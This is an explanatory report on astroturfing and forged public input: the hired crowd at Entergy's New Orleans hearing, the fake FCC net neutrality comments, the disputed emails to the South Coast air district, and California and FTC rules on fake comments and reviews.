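This law also has limits. Agents of foreign companies can often register under the weaker Lobbying Disclosure Act instead. In February 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under it only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. Operators who stay abroad, like those behind the Burke Institute, have little reason to register.

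The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, covers paid messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections. Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor, with a link to further details such as the amount spent. If Harrow paid for posts urging Europeans to oppose a deposit law, readers would see on each post that Harrow was the sponsor, without having to search a register.

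The regulation does not treat opinions that people express in a personal capacity as advertising. This exemption is necessary because every political post would otherwise need paperwork, but astroturfers can abuse it by presenting paid messages as personal opinions. A sponsor who has hidden its payments will not add a label, so somebody still has to find the payments. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising on their services in the EU, which made openly paid messages scarcer but did not affect covert ones.

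### A hired crowd in New Orleans

These laws mostly concern letters and advertisements, but a sponsor can also hire a crowd. On 16 October 2017, New Orleans held a public hearing on a gas-fired power plant that the electricity company Entergy New Orleans wanted to build for about $210 million. Supporters in orange T-shirts dominated the room. Dozens of them had received $60 to attend or $200 to deliver a prewritten speech, and some were professional actors.

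The Lens' *Documents show Entergy, PR firm knew more about astroturfing campaign* (2018) drew on thousands of pages that Entergy gave to the city council. They show that Entergy paid the Hawthorn Group, a public relations firm, which hired Crowds on Demand, a Los Angeles company that supplies people for protests and meetings. Hawthorn had first proposed a campaign costing up to $663,000, with a permanent organisation and thousands of Facebook members, but Entergy was short of time and bought a crowd instead.

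For the October hearing, Hawthorn offered 75 supporters and ten speakers for $28,680. At the rates The Lens reported, those 85 people would have received $6,500 in total, less than a quarter of the price. Most of the rest would have gone to the two firms, which recruited and managed the crowd and kept it at a distance from the client. Hawthorn charged another $22,478 for 30 supporters and ten speakers at a committee meeting on 21 February 2018. With extra T-shirts, the campaign cost about $55,000.

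In the planning emails, Hawthorn's president, Suzanne Hammelman, told Crowds on Demand that it must not reveal the client. In the released documents, she never named Crowds on Demand to Entergy, describing it only as a good local organiser. She asked what the recruits would say if someone asked whether they were being paid. Adam Swart, the head of Crowds on Demand, replied that some clients preferred not to say anything untruthful and others did not mind. He and Hammelman agreed that the recruits would say neither yes nor no. Entergy's communications manager, Yolanda Pollard, asked whether union leaders should wear the orange shirts too. Hammelman liked the idea because dressing the company's real supporters like the hired ones would lead to fewer questions about who everyone was.

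Unlike letters, a crowd can also take up seats. Before the February meeting, an Entergy vice-president urged colleagues to get their people in ahead of a bus of residents from eastern New Orleans. Swart promised to have the speakers there two hours early. The room filled, and security guards shut the doors with opponents still in the hallway.

The scheme came to light because Danil Faust, a former candidate for the state legislature, recognised his friend Keith Keough among the recruits at the October hearing. Keough, who was wearing an orange shirt, put a finger to his lips. He later confirmed that he had been paid, and Faust posted about it on Twitter within a week of the hearing. Swart thought Faust was bluffing and not credible enough to worry about. Pollard heard three separate allegations of payment before the final vote. According to the documents, Pollard never asked Hawthorn whether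 the allegations were true, but did ask for talking points in case somebody raised them. Nobody raised them, and the council approved the plant by 6–1 on 8 March 2018.

Two months later The Lens published the accounts of Keough and two others, and Entergy admitted that people had received money. It blamed Hawthorn, which said it had not authorised payments. Swart distanced himself from his recruiters' emphasis on money. But the council's investigators concluded that Entergy "knew or should have known" what was happening. Earthjustice's *Judge Sides With New Orleans Residents in Fight Against Dirty Gas Plant* quotes a text message in which Charles Rice, Entergy New Orleans's chief executive, promised to pay if Hawthorn could get more people.

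"Knew or should have known" is a stricter standard than the direct knowledge New York's Attorney General looked for in the net neutrality case, because a sponsor that ignores obvious warnings is still responsible.

In February 2019 the New Orleans City Council unanimously imposed a $5 million penalty on Entergy, about ninety times the price of the crowd. When the council first proposed that sum, it described it as the largest single penalty in its history. The *Resolution and Order Imposing Sanctions* (2019) also required ethics training for managers and a code of conduct to prevent astroturfing, and it barred Entergy from passing the costs on to customers.

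Yet Entergy kept the plant. Its settlement offer depended on the council leaving the approval in place, and The Lens' *Entergy fined $5 million, can move forward with new power plant* (2019) reported that the vote automatically withdrew proposals to cancel it. The council relied on the investigators' finding that the actors' comments had not changed the formal record of the case. That finding is true of the technical evidence, but it does not measure how much a room full of people in orange shirts had reassured the politicians who voted. The penalty was about 2.4% of the cost of the plant, an amount some companies might accept.

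The council could act because it regulates the city's electricity company. Its resolution relied on that power and on a utility's duties to its regulator, and did not mention a general law against hiring crowds. If Harrow had packed the same chamber to oppose a bottle deposit, the council would have had no such power over it.

### Paying for the bus or paying for the belief

Swart argued that Crowds on Demand pays people to make sure they turn up and stay on message, and that they can still be real supporters. This argument is self-serving but partly right. Unions hire buses for demonstrations, charities pay for train tickets, and salaried campaign staff attend their own rallies. A care worker may be able to speak at a weekday hearing only if someone makes up the lost wages. A law banning all payment for attending would mostly silence people who cannot afford a day off.

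The recipient's obligations distinguish these cases from the orange shirts more clearly than the amount of money does, since $60 is a plausible sum for an evening's lost pay. Someone who receives a bus ticket can say what they like when they get off the bus, and has no reason to hide the ticket. The New Orleans recruits received scripts, signed non-disclosure agreements and were supposed to dodge questions about money. The council's investigators found that they were posing as citizens who genuinely supported the plant.

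Even so, a few of them may have liked the plant, and officials can't reliably test what a speaker believes. They can more easily ask speakers whether anyone paid them to come, and who. A councillor can then decide how much weight to give a speech for which Entergy paid $200, and the care worker can explain that the payment covers lost wages and continue speaking.

Recent bills differ on whether the problem is the payment or its concealment. Senator Ted Cruz's Stop FUNDERs Act, introduced in 2025, would let prosecutors use racketeering law against people who finance riots. It is aimed at violence, and nobody in New Orleans rioted. SB 1369, a 2026 California bill, would still let people hire petition circulators but would require the circulators to say that they are being paid before handing anyone the petition. As of 1 September, the bill had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's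 decision, according to the California Assembly Elections Committee's *Elections-Related Measures Approved by the Legislature in 2026* (2026).

California's experience with online influencers shows that such a duty also needs a penalty. State law already required influencers to disclose when a political campaign had paid for a post. But Adam Silver, who chairs the state's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), said in Campaigns & Elections' *Q&A* (2026) that the commission could not punish an influencer who did not disclose the payment. It could only pursue a campaign that had failed to tell the influencer about the rule. AB 1130, another bill awaiting the governor's decision on 1 September, would allow penalties against influencers.

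Silver is also concerned about "trend simulation", in which a campaign pays outside agencies to post thousands of short video clips at once without disclosing the payment. Like a hired crowd, the clips imitate popular interest, but their first target is the platform's algorithm. If the algorithm classifies the burst as a real trend, it shows the clips to many more people for free. Silver said the practice was common in entertainment but did not know of a political case that the commission had dealt with.

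### California's ban

California also prohibits the deception itself. The Political Reform Act, which voters approved in June 1974 after the Watergate scandal, forbids lobbyists to attempt to create "a fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor" towards a proposed law or state regulation. It also forbids them to cause anyone to send state officials a message in the name of an invented person, or of a real person who has not consented. The wording does not depend on any technology, so it applies to an AI-generated email as well as to a forged telegram.

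The legislature extended the ban to lobbying firms in 1985. According to the California Assembly Elections Committee's *AB 1736* (2026), the FPPC's records show one enforcement action under these rules. In 2012, a lobbying firm and a lobbyist were fined $2,000 over a message sent to the legislature in 2011 on behalf of a coalition that did not exist.

The ban did not explicitly cover lobbyists' clients. The Act did not clearly forbid a company with a lobbyist in Sacramento from having its marketing department send the fake letters, as long as the lobbyist was not involved. AB 1736, by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, closes this gap by extending the ban to "lobbyist employers", meaning anyone who employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm to influence state decisions. The Assembly passed it 74–0 and the Senate 36–0, and the governor signed it on 13 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

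Pellerin presented the bill as a response to AI and told the committee that bots had sent the FCC over 22 million comments in the net neutrality case. That figure was the total, including real comments, and many of the fake ones used real people's names. The mistake doesn't undermine the bill, which covers the use of real people's names as well as invented ones.

The new law still doesn't ban much of what Harrow could do. The table shows only whether this ban applies, and other laws, such as those against filing false documents, might cover some of the same conduct.

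| What Harrow does | Banned before 2027? | Banned from 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| Its lobbyist sends state legislators letters from invented residents | Yes | Yes |
| It has a lobbyist, but its marketing department sends the letters | Not clearly | Yes |
| It has no lobbyist and sends the letters itself | No | No |
| Its lobbyist sends the invented letters to a city council | No | No |
| Its marketing department recruits real supporters and hides Harrow's role | No | Probably not |

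The third row is the most serious gap, because a sponsor can avoid the ban by relying entirely on astroturfing. The ban applies to all of Harrow if it hires one lobbyist to argue its case openly, but not if it hires none and spends the money on fake residents. A group of companies could do the same by setting up a nonprofit with no lobbyist of its own to run the campaign. The vendor may also escape the ban, since a firm that supplies names or software and never deals with officials can argue that it is not a lobbyist, a lobbying firm or a lobbyist employer.

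The other large gap is local government, because the Act's lobbying rules cover the legislature and state agencies but not cities, counties or other local bodies. The ban would not cover Harrow's original letters to a town council or a Californian version of the Entergy case. It also does not protect the regional agency that received the 20,000 emails against the air-quality rule. Yet local bodies may be easier to mislead, because a few dozen messages can look like a large response there.

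The last row concerns secrecy. A separate part of the Act forbids lobbyists and lobbying firms to deceive officials about any material fact, which might include who organised a letter campaign. AB 1736 does not extend that part to their employers. The law therefore probably still does not cover a company that uses real supporters and conceals its own role, as long as its lobbyist is not involved.

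The Act also leaves unclear when an employer "causes" a fake message. If Harrow orders real signatures from a vendor and the vendor invents them, Harrow can argue that it caused an honest campaign and the vendor caused the fraud. The clause has no equivalent of "knew or should have known", and a single case about a non-existent coalition gives little guidance.

### Why the ban has hardly ever led to a fine

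One fine in half a century may mean that the ban works, or that violations go undetected. Lobbyists depend on their reputation with the officials they meet, and most would not risk it by forging letters. The committee's staff knew of no evidence of a widespread problem in California with invented senders or names used without consent. But nobody has been looking very hard, and an official who is fooled by a fake letter has no reason to complain.

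The FPPC's ordinary work suggests a more practical explanation, which is that a late filing is easier to prove than a fictitious appearance of support. FPPC's *First Quarter Update 2026* (2026) lists three significant lobbying cases, all involving reports that employers filed late, with fines from $300 to $425. An official can prove a late filing by comparing two dates. To prove a fictitious appearance of support, the official would have to contact the supposed supporters, find the vendor and trace the money to a sponsor. In New Orleans, that took outside investigators nearly three months and two deadline extensions, even though they started with an admission that the payments had happened. During that time, they complained that Entergy was resisting their requests for documents.

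AB 1736 gives the FPPC more people to investigate without adding investigators. In the FPPC's *Legislative Update*, Nakano (2026) calls the bill's cost to the commission "minor and absorbable". For a different bill, on compulsory training for candidates, the commission expected to spend $405,000 in the first year, including on a new enforcement post. The commission sponsored the extended ban but evidently did not expect many cases.

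The votes also help explain why legislators choose bans. No organisation registered opposition to AB 1736, since hardly anyone will publicly defend forging letters. Section 220 affected honest advocacy groups as well as dishonest ones, and they fought it. A ban on forgery therefore passes more easily, but it depends on somebody discovering the fraud.

A dishonest sponsor could also ignore a disclosure law, but the violation would be much easier to prove. An investigator who had an invoice for Harrow's campaign and found no matching entry in the register would have most of the evidence needed, without having to establish which of 20,000 residents exist.

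## How have agencies dealt with forged public comments?

Before a US federal agency changes a regulation, it usually has to publish the proposal and invite public comment. In 2017, the FCC received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules. Nearly 18 million were fake, including over 8.5 million from the broadband industry's contractors and 7.7 million from one student.

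The student invented the commenters, probably taking their names and addresses from FakeNameGenerator.com, according to MediaPost's *Broadband Industry Financed Phony Comments Against Net Neutrality*. James's office found that the FCC's site had few, if any, measures to stop people from submitting comments with automated software, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). The contractors' comments were harder to recognise as fake because they used the names and contact details of real people.

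The FCC did little about either kind. In May 2017, after reports of suspicious comments, the campaign group Fight for the Future set up a website where people could check whether the FCC had a comment in their name. By December, New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman was investigating. The FCC's general counsel replied that the suspect comments would not affect the decision, because the agency did not make policy by tallying the comments on each side. The FCC voted for repeal on 14 December. It left New York to find out who had forged the comments, and the state did not publish its findings until 2021.

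### How the contractors got the names

The industry had planned to recruit most of its supporters through "co-registration", in which companies offer consumers a reward for their personal details and show them other invitations alongside it. Law & Crime reported that someone signing up for a discounted children's film, or a free trial of a "male enhancement" product, would also see a request to oppose net neutrality. Online advertisements were supposed to supply the remaining 20% or so. Even if the plan had worked, many of the supporters would have signed up mainly for the reward.

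One of the contractors was a small Californian advertising firm, which BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* identifies as LCX Digital. Two intermediaries, one of them a political consultancy, stood between it and Broadband for America. LCX claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to have comments submitted in their names, but none of them had agreed. It had copied about 1.4 million of the names from a stolen database that appeared online in 2016. Most of the other 100,000 were names it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier.

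An intermediary had received that earlier list and could have discovered the fraud by comparing two files. The broadband companies and their lobbying firm had a more obvious warning, because people complained after finding comments in their own names. James listed these complaints among the red flags the organisers ignored, but they did not amount to the direct knowledge her office was looking for.

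### What the forgers paid

James's office settled with three contractors in May 2021 and with three more in 2023. Insurance Journal (2023) gives the number of fake comments for each company and the 2023 payments, and MediaPost gives the 2021 payments. The last column of the table shows the ratio between each company's payment and its number of fake comments.

| Company | Fake net neutrality comments | Payment | Payment per comment |
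|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent (2021) | About 4.8 million | $3.7 million | 77 cents |
| React2Media (2021) | About 329,000 | $550,000 | $1.67 |
| Opt-Intelligence (2021) | More than 250,000 | $150,000 | Under 60 cents |
| LCX (2023) | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 33 cents |
| Lead ID (2023) | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2 cents |
| Ifficient (2023) | More than 840,000 | $85,000 | 10 cents |

The comments in the table add up to more than 9 million, probably because Ifficient was an intermediary. It passed on responses from lead generators it had hired, and another company's total may include some of those responses.

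The industry spent $4.2 million on the campaign, or about 49 cents for each of the 8.5 million fake comments. The six contractors together paid just over $5 million in penalties, or 59 cents per comment, which was slightly more than the whole campaign budget. But the lead generators had also worked on other campaigns, which produced more than 1 million fake comments to agencies and more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions. LCX alone fabricated the responses behind about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal office that manages offshore energy. Spread across all of these campaigns, the penalties come to less than 40 cents per fake message.

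Vendors will also consider the chance of getting caught. If investigators caught one campaign in five, a penalty of 59 cents per comment would amount to an expected penalty of about 12 cents. The total would also be smaller for a local campaign. If Harrow's vendor forged 20,000 letters about the bottle deposit and paid at the New York rate, it would owe $11,800, which many companies would consider a small amount to pay to defeat a law.

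New York penalized one intermediary, Ifficient, for fabrications that began with its subcontractors. Ifficient had hired the lead generators and passed their fake responses to its client. The lobbying firm and the broadband companies, which were further up the same chain, paid no penalty. The contractors that settled in 2021 had to adopt reforms for any future advocacy work, but by then the repeal they had worked for was more than three years old.

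### Twenty thousand emails in Los Angeles

Far fewer comments can overwhelm a local agency. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules meant to shift home heater sales from gas to electric heat pumps. Manufacturers would have had targets for electric sales, rising from 30% in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and would have paid a fee of $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

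The rules drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition, while most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The board rejected them by 7 votes to 5. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Takemura traces the emails to Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant who had hired CiviClick, which sells what it calls an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. Klink has not said who paid for the campaign, and that connection does not establish it.

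Klink said the emails had made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but the claim appeared in a sponsored article, and consultants have an interest in saying such things. The board had other reasons to hesitate. Government Technology reported that a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue the district over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. Still, two changed votes would have reversed the result, and agency staff thought the emails had almost certainly had an influence.

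Some of the emails looked odd. One thanked the district's executive director, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address, which may be because advocacy platforms can send messages for people who have agreed to them. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described outreach to more than half a million people in the region. If 20,000 of them had agreed to send an email, that would be about one in 25, which is not absurd.

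### What five replies can show

The district tried to settle the question by contacting 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who answered, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three out of five is 60%, so it is tempting to conclude that about 12,000 of the emails were forgeries. But five answers are too few for that. Suppose for the moment that the five people were a random sample of all the supposed senders, and call the true share of forgeries *p*. The probability of exactly *k* denials in five answers is then

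C(5, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(5 − *k*),

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of five. A 95% confidence interval leaves out values of *p* that would make the actual result very surprising. If *p* were below about 15%, three or more denials would occur less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above about 95%, three or fewer would occur less than 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from roughly 15% to 95%, or from about 3,000 forged emails to about 19,000.

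Even that range is too narrow, because the five people who chose to answer were not a random sample and may have differed from the other 167. The share of forged messages among the 172 could be anywhere from 2%, if all 167 had sent their emails, to 99%, if none had. People who discover that someone has used their name may be angry and more likely to reply, which would make forgery look more common than it was. But a forger working from an old marketing list would use many dead email addresses, whose owners would never see the question, and this would make forgery look rarer than it was. And if staff began with the most suspicious emails when they chose the 172, even a full set of answers would be weak evidence about the rest.

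The district contacted enough people, but too few replied. If all 172 had answered and 60% had denied sending anything, the interval would have been about 52% to 67%. Contacting only 30 people would have been more useful if staff had telephoned or visited them until all had answered. With 18 denials out of 30, the interval would have been about 41% to 77%. An agency that suspects forgery should therefore choose a small random sample and follow up persistently with everyone in it.

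The three denials could still be grounds for an investigation, because a single forged message can be an offence and a prosecutor would not need to know the total before starting. Investigators could demand CiviClick's records, which ought to show who agreed to send an email and when. But they would have to check those records with the people named in them, because LCX fabricated nearly all of its records of consent in at least three other campaigns.

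Environmental groups asked California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Takemura reported that neither had opened a formal investigation by mid-March 2026. California lawmakers made a similar request that month, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club is also an interested party, because it supported the heating rules.

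### Who sent it and what wrote it

News reports often described the South Coast emails as AI-generated, but Clevinger denies that CiviClick used AI in this campaign. A Sierra Club campaigner did not believe the denial. The company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The district examined the emails' language and metadata and found the emails suspicious, but did not conclude that AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

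Even if the denial is true, the three people could still be victims. LCX needed only a list of names, and could have attached the same typed paragraph to all of them. A chatbot could also have drafted an email for a resident who was happy to send it. Only the forgery would be a problem for the district, but even a perfect detector of AI writing would miss it and flag the resident's email.

Officials checking for forged comments should ask "Did you agree to send this?" rather than "Did you write this?", because honest people who signed a template would have to answer no to the second question. Ideally the agency would include the comment's text, since someone may agree to support a campaign without seeing the words sent in their name.

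A September 2026 dispute over letters about the Paramount merger shows why a letter's wording matters as well as its sender's identity. An AI form for writing the letters reportedly reversed the message that one user had entered. An identity check would have found nothing wrong, because the sender was real and wanted to write, but the letter attributed to them an opinion they did not hold.

### Other cases

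In the San Francisco Bay Area, where the air district plans to phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes, the Common Sense Coalition also used a software platform called Speak4 to email the district's board members. The Bay Area Council, a business association, organised the coalition. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had not sent the messages in their names. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that at least 85 letters came from the software company. These were not necessarily all forged, since people can agree to have a platform send letters for them.

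In the spring of 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. Green obtained lobbying disclosures showing that Chevron gave about $150,000 between April and June to the Bay Area Council, of which it is a member. The council did not say what the money was for. The emails the Chronicle checked were from 2025, so the payment is weak evidence that Chevron financed them. Lobbying disclosures can show that a company gave money to a group without showing which campaign, if any, the money funded.

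In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails that CiviClick had helped to produce in favour of a gas pipeline, believing they came from constituents. The constituents named as senders did not know what the commissioners were talking about. Replying to the named person's own address may expose a forgery even when the name is real and the argument is plausible, but checking this way is much harder with 20,000 letters than with two.

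Some services produce many comments without forging any. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets a person register an objection to housing developments, then automatically submits it against every project under review. The objector is real and opposes the projects, but an official who receives the objection may assume that the person has looked at the plans for that project.

### New rules for the comment box

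James's report recommended that agencies at least use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from software, and that they monitor automated traffic. It also said that intermediaries that submit comments for other people should identify themselves and everyone who helped produce the comments. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* adds that advocacy groups should make sure they have valid consent before sending a comment in someone's name, and that legislators should strengthen the laws against unauthorised comments.

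A CAPTCHA might have slowed the student down, but it would have been less useful against the lead generators, because it cannot test whether the person solving the puzzle is the person named on the comment. Requiring intermediaries to identify themselves would have helped more. If every comment from LCX had carried LCX's name, the FCC could have contacted a few dozen of the supposed senders and, on finding that none had agreed, set the whole batch aside. Instead, it had to look for LCX's forgeries among 22 million comments. This rule would do little harm to honest campaigns, since a trade union has no reason to hide that it collected its members' letters. A dishonest vendor could submit comments one at a time and leave its name off, but it would lose the convenience of sending them in bulk.

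The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedures, had already advised agencies on mass and computer-generated comments. A 2024 bill in Congress aimed to put those recommendations into effect, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Technology and Public Commenting* (2024). The centre was less concerned about false impressions of public opinion than about agencies missing useful information among large amounts of repeated or computer-written text. President Biden had also told the White House office that reviews regulations to consider new guidance or tools for handling comments. Revesz (2024), who ran the office, described that work in November, two months before the administration left power.

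Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), quoting Bloomberg, noted that by the summer of 2026 some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI might have written. Such a filter would reject comments from honest residents who used a chatbot but accept forgeries that people had typed, like LCX's. It would be particularly unfair to people who write poorly or are not fluent in English, because they gain the most from help with drafting.

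California's SB 1159, which became law on 30 September 2026, instead excludes AI systems from the definition of a "person" in several state laws, including those on public records and local bodies' meetings, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced the bill after the South Coast case. Planning Magazine described the proposal as allowing agencies to ignore AI-generated feedback.

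The definition is useful against a bot that openly takes part as a bot, or an AI agent that files thousands of records requests on its own behalf. It would have helped little in Los Angeles, where every email carried a human name, because the district would still have had to find out whether that person had agreed to the email. The definition also can't sensibly exclude people who use AI to express their own views. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) acknowledges that generative AI has made it easier for individuals to take part by helping them draft comments.

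The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, has proposed a narrower rule that would let agencies disregard submissions "shown to have been fraudulently transmitted by bots or automated systems". The words "shown" and "fraudulently" protect honest users, but they leave agencies with the problem of the 172 emails. An agency would need evidence of fraud, probably before a deadline, and South Coast could not establish how many messages were forged even months after the vote.

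South Coast is considering a secure portal and human verification for every comment. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club wants the emails investigated, but warned in Planning Magazine that extra safeguards will discourage people from commenting.

### Should agencies count comments?

All these measures are meant to make the number of comments more trustworthy. In its reply to New York, the FCC suggested that the number should not matter, which would mean that 8.5 million forged comments should have had no more influence than one. A federal agency invites comments to learn about facts and arguments it may have missed, and it has to give reasons for its decision. If 20,000 people make the same point about the cost of heaters, the agency has to answer that point only once.

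The industry evidently expected the comments to have more influence. One of its executives, a former FCC chairman, told colleagues that they wanted Ajit Pai, then the chairman, to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". The comments could help defend a decision Pai already favoured, even if no FCC lawyer cited the total. An agency that says it does not count comments should therefore not publicise how many it receives.

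Agencies may be more tempted to count comments now that software can sort them by position. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments and detect their sentiment. Sorting can help staff find the comments worth reading, but it also makes it easy to total the comments for and against a rule, and 8.5 million forgeries would dominate those totals.

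Elected boards have a better reason to count comments, because they are supposed to consider what residents want, but the count is a poor measure of that. Even if all the South Coast emails had been genuine, they would have come from about one resident in 850, and a campaign had sought out those residents. A survey of 1,000 people chosen at random would have estimated the share of the public opposed to the rules to within about three percentage points. The Brennan Center recommends surveys of people known to have used a public service, along with more opportunities to take part in person.

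Letters show how strongly people feel, which a survey can miss. Cabaldon, a former mayor, argues that the public comment system depends on writing taking some effort, because officials can infer from that effort that the subject matters to the writer. AI weakens that signal even when no one commits fraud. If residents can produce a polished page with one click, a mayor who receives pages from 500 of them cannot tell how many would have written one themselves.

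Even an agency that never counted comments could be misled by made-up accounts of personal experience. If a shopkeeper writes that storing returned bottles would take up a quarter of the shop, that is evidence about the effects of Harrow's deposit law, and officials might reasonably change the rule because of it. Campaigns that copied one letter 20,000 times supplied at most one such story. With a language model, Harrow's vendor can write 20,000 different shopkeepers' stories, with figures for floor space and wages, and officials may believe several of them.

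An agency that receives 20,000 comments needs to verify only the few factual claims that would change its decision. It can phone the people who made those claims and ask for evidence, such as a visit to the shop a commenter describes.

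## What did the fight against fake reviews achieve?

A product review, like the shopkeeper's letter about returned bottles, claims that a particular person had a particular experience. A shop can't visit every reviewer, but it often knows who bought what. Consumer law also prohibited lying to customers long before online shops existed. Each violation of an American rule on fake reviews can now bring a fine of up to $53,088, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces most federal consumer law, has brought few cases under the rule. Shops may have achieved more by requiring reviewers to buy the product and deleting fakes quickly.

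### From general law to a specific rule

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which include inventing a satisfied customer. Since 1980 the FTC has explained how the law applies to recommendations in its Endorsement Guides, last updated in July 2023, according to Keller and Heckman's *FTC Warns 10 Companies to Comply with the Consumer Review Rule*. Under the Guides, people who recommend a product should disclose any connection with the seller that the audience would not expect, such as a payment. In one example, a manufacturer pays real customers $20 each for positive reviews. The FTC considers those reviews deceptive even if they mention the $20, because the customers had to be positive to earn it. But the Guides only interpret the law, and breaking them carries no fine of its own.

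States used similar general laws. In 2013 Eric Schneiderman, the New York Attorney General who later began the net neutrality investigation, settled with 19 firms over fake reviews. His investigators had posed as the owner of a Brooklyn yogurt shop and asked marketing companies for help with bad reviews. Some offered to write good ones. Freelancers in countries such as Bangladesh and the Philippines wrote many of the fake reviews for $1 to $10 each. The 19 firms paid a little over $350,000 in total, an average of about $18,000 each.

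The FTC sometimes settled fake-review cases without collecting any money. In 2019 it settled with the cosmetics company Sunday Riley, whose staff had posted fake reviews of its products on the website of the retailer Sephora. The company had to stop but paid nothing, and two of the five commissioners objected.

In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use its usual route to court to get refunds for consumers. To use the main remaining route, the FTC had to win an administrative case, wait for any appeal to finish, and then bring a second case in federal court, where it had to prove that the company had been fraudulent or dishonest. If a company has violated a specific rule, the FTC can skip the administrative case and can also ask for fines. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), usually called the Consumer Review Rule, gave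 it this faster route for fake reviews when it took effect on 21 October 2024.

### What the rule prohibits

Suppose Harrow Drinks starts selling a reusable water bottle online. The table shows how the rule applies to some ways the company could improve the bottle's reputation.

| What happens | Does it violate the rule? |
|---|---|
| Harrow's staff write reviews as invented customers | Yes |
| A broker sells Harrow reviews by people who never used the bottle | Yes for the broker; for Harrow, if it knew or should have known |
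| Harrow offers a $5 coupon for any review, good or bad | No |
| Harrow offers the coupon only for five-star reviews | Yes, even if the reviews mention it |
| Harrow's chief executive praises the bottle without mentioning the job | Yes |
| Harrow's website hides reviews below four stars but implies that it shows them all | Yes |
| Harrow buys 10,000 followers that it knows are bots, to look more popular | Yes |
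| A shop displays fake reviews of the bottle that it neither wrote nor bought | No |

The rule has no separate offence for AI-written reviews, but the FTC says it covers the realistic fakes that AI tools let people produce quickly, cheaply and in large numbers. The test is whether the reviewer exists, used the product and had the experience described. A customer can therefore use a chatbot to write an honest review. An employee who writes a false review breaks the rule whether or not they use AI. The FTC also changed its draft to avoid accidentally banning virtual influencers, the computer-generated characters that some companies use in advertising.

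Businesses disputed how explicitly a company must ask for praise before its offer counts as buying a positive review. One trade association defended offers such as "Tell us how much you loved your visit to John's Steakhouse", with a $5 coupon as the reward. The FTC replied that customers could reasonably think they had to be enthusiastic to get the coupon, and it extended the ban to offers that only imply this condition. Companies may still offer a discount for a review, as long as they don't state or imply that it must be positive. The FTC also rejected disclosure of the payment as a solution, because many shoppers look only at the average star rating and would never see the disclosure.

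The FTC dropped a proposed ban on "review hijacking", in which a seller attaches the reviews of one product to a substantially different one, because it could not settle what "substantially different" meant. It also declined to require proof of purchase, and it exempted websites that merely host reviews. Several consumer groups and individuals wanted the FTC to impose duties on those websites. The FTC replied that it was concentrating on clearly deceptive conduct, but that platforms still bear significant responsibility for fighting fake reviews.

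### What a business has to know

The rule is stricter with people who make fake reviews than with people who buy them. The clause on writing, creating or selling fakes has no knowledge requirement. A company that buys reviews violates the rule only if it "knew or should have known" that they were false, the same phrase that the New Orleans investigators used about Entergy.

A company that buys reviews has no general duty to investigate them. If Harrow sends free bottles to 500 people through an agency and reviews arrive over the following weeks, it can usually accept them. It has to look more closely if 400 arrive in one night, or if several praise the battery life of a bottle that has no battery. The FTC gives an example from one of its own cases. It alleged that Google asked radio presenters to recommend a smartphone from a script but refused to provide them with the phone. An advertiser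 in that position has good reason to suspect that the presenters have never used the phone.

To fine a company, the FTC must show that the company actually knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited by the rule, or that the circumstances made this obvious. It can seek refunds for customers without proving that, so a careless buyer of fake reviews may have to return customers' money without also paying a fine.

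Trade associations thought "should have known" was too vague and would discourage businesses from using reviews at all. Amazon suggested "knew or consciously avoided" instead, which would cover a company that ignored repeated complaints. The FTC kept the lower standard, reasoning that the rule already protected honest businesses enough by exempting review hosting and general requests to customers for reviews. The FTC's decision seems right, since proving that someone deliberately avoided a fact is nearly as hard as proving that they knew it. Under a similar standard, the complaints about forged net neutrality comments might have been enough to make the broadband companies liable too.

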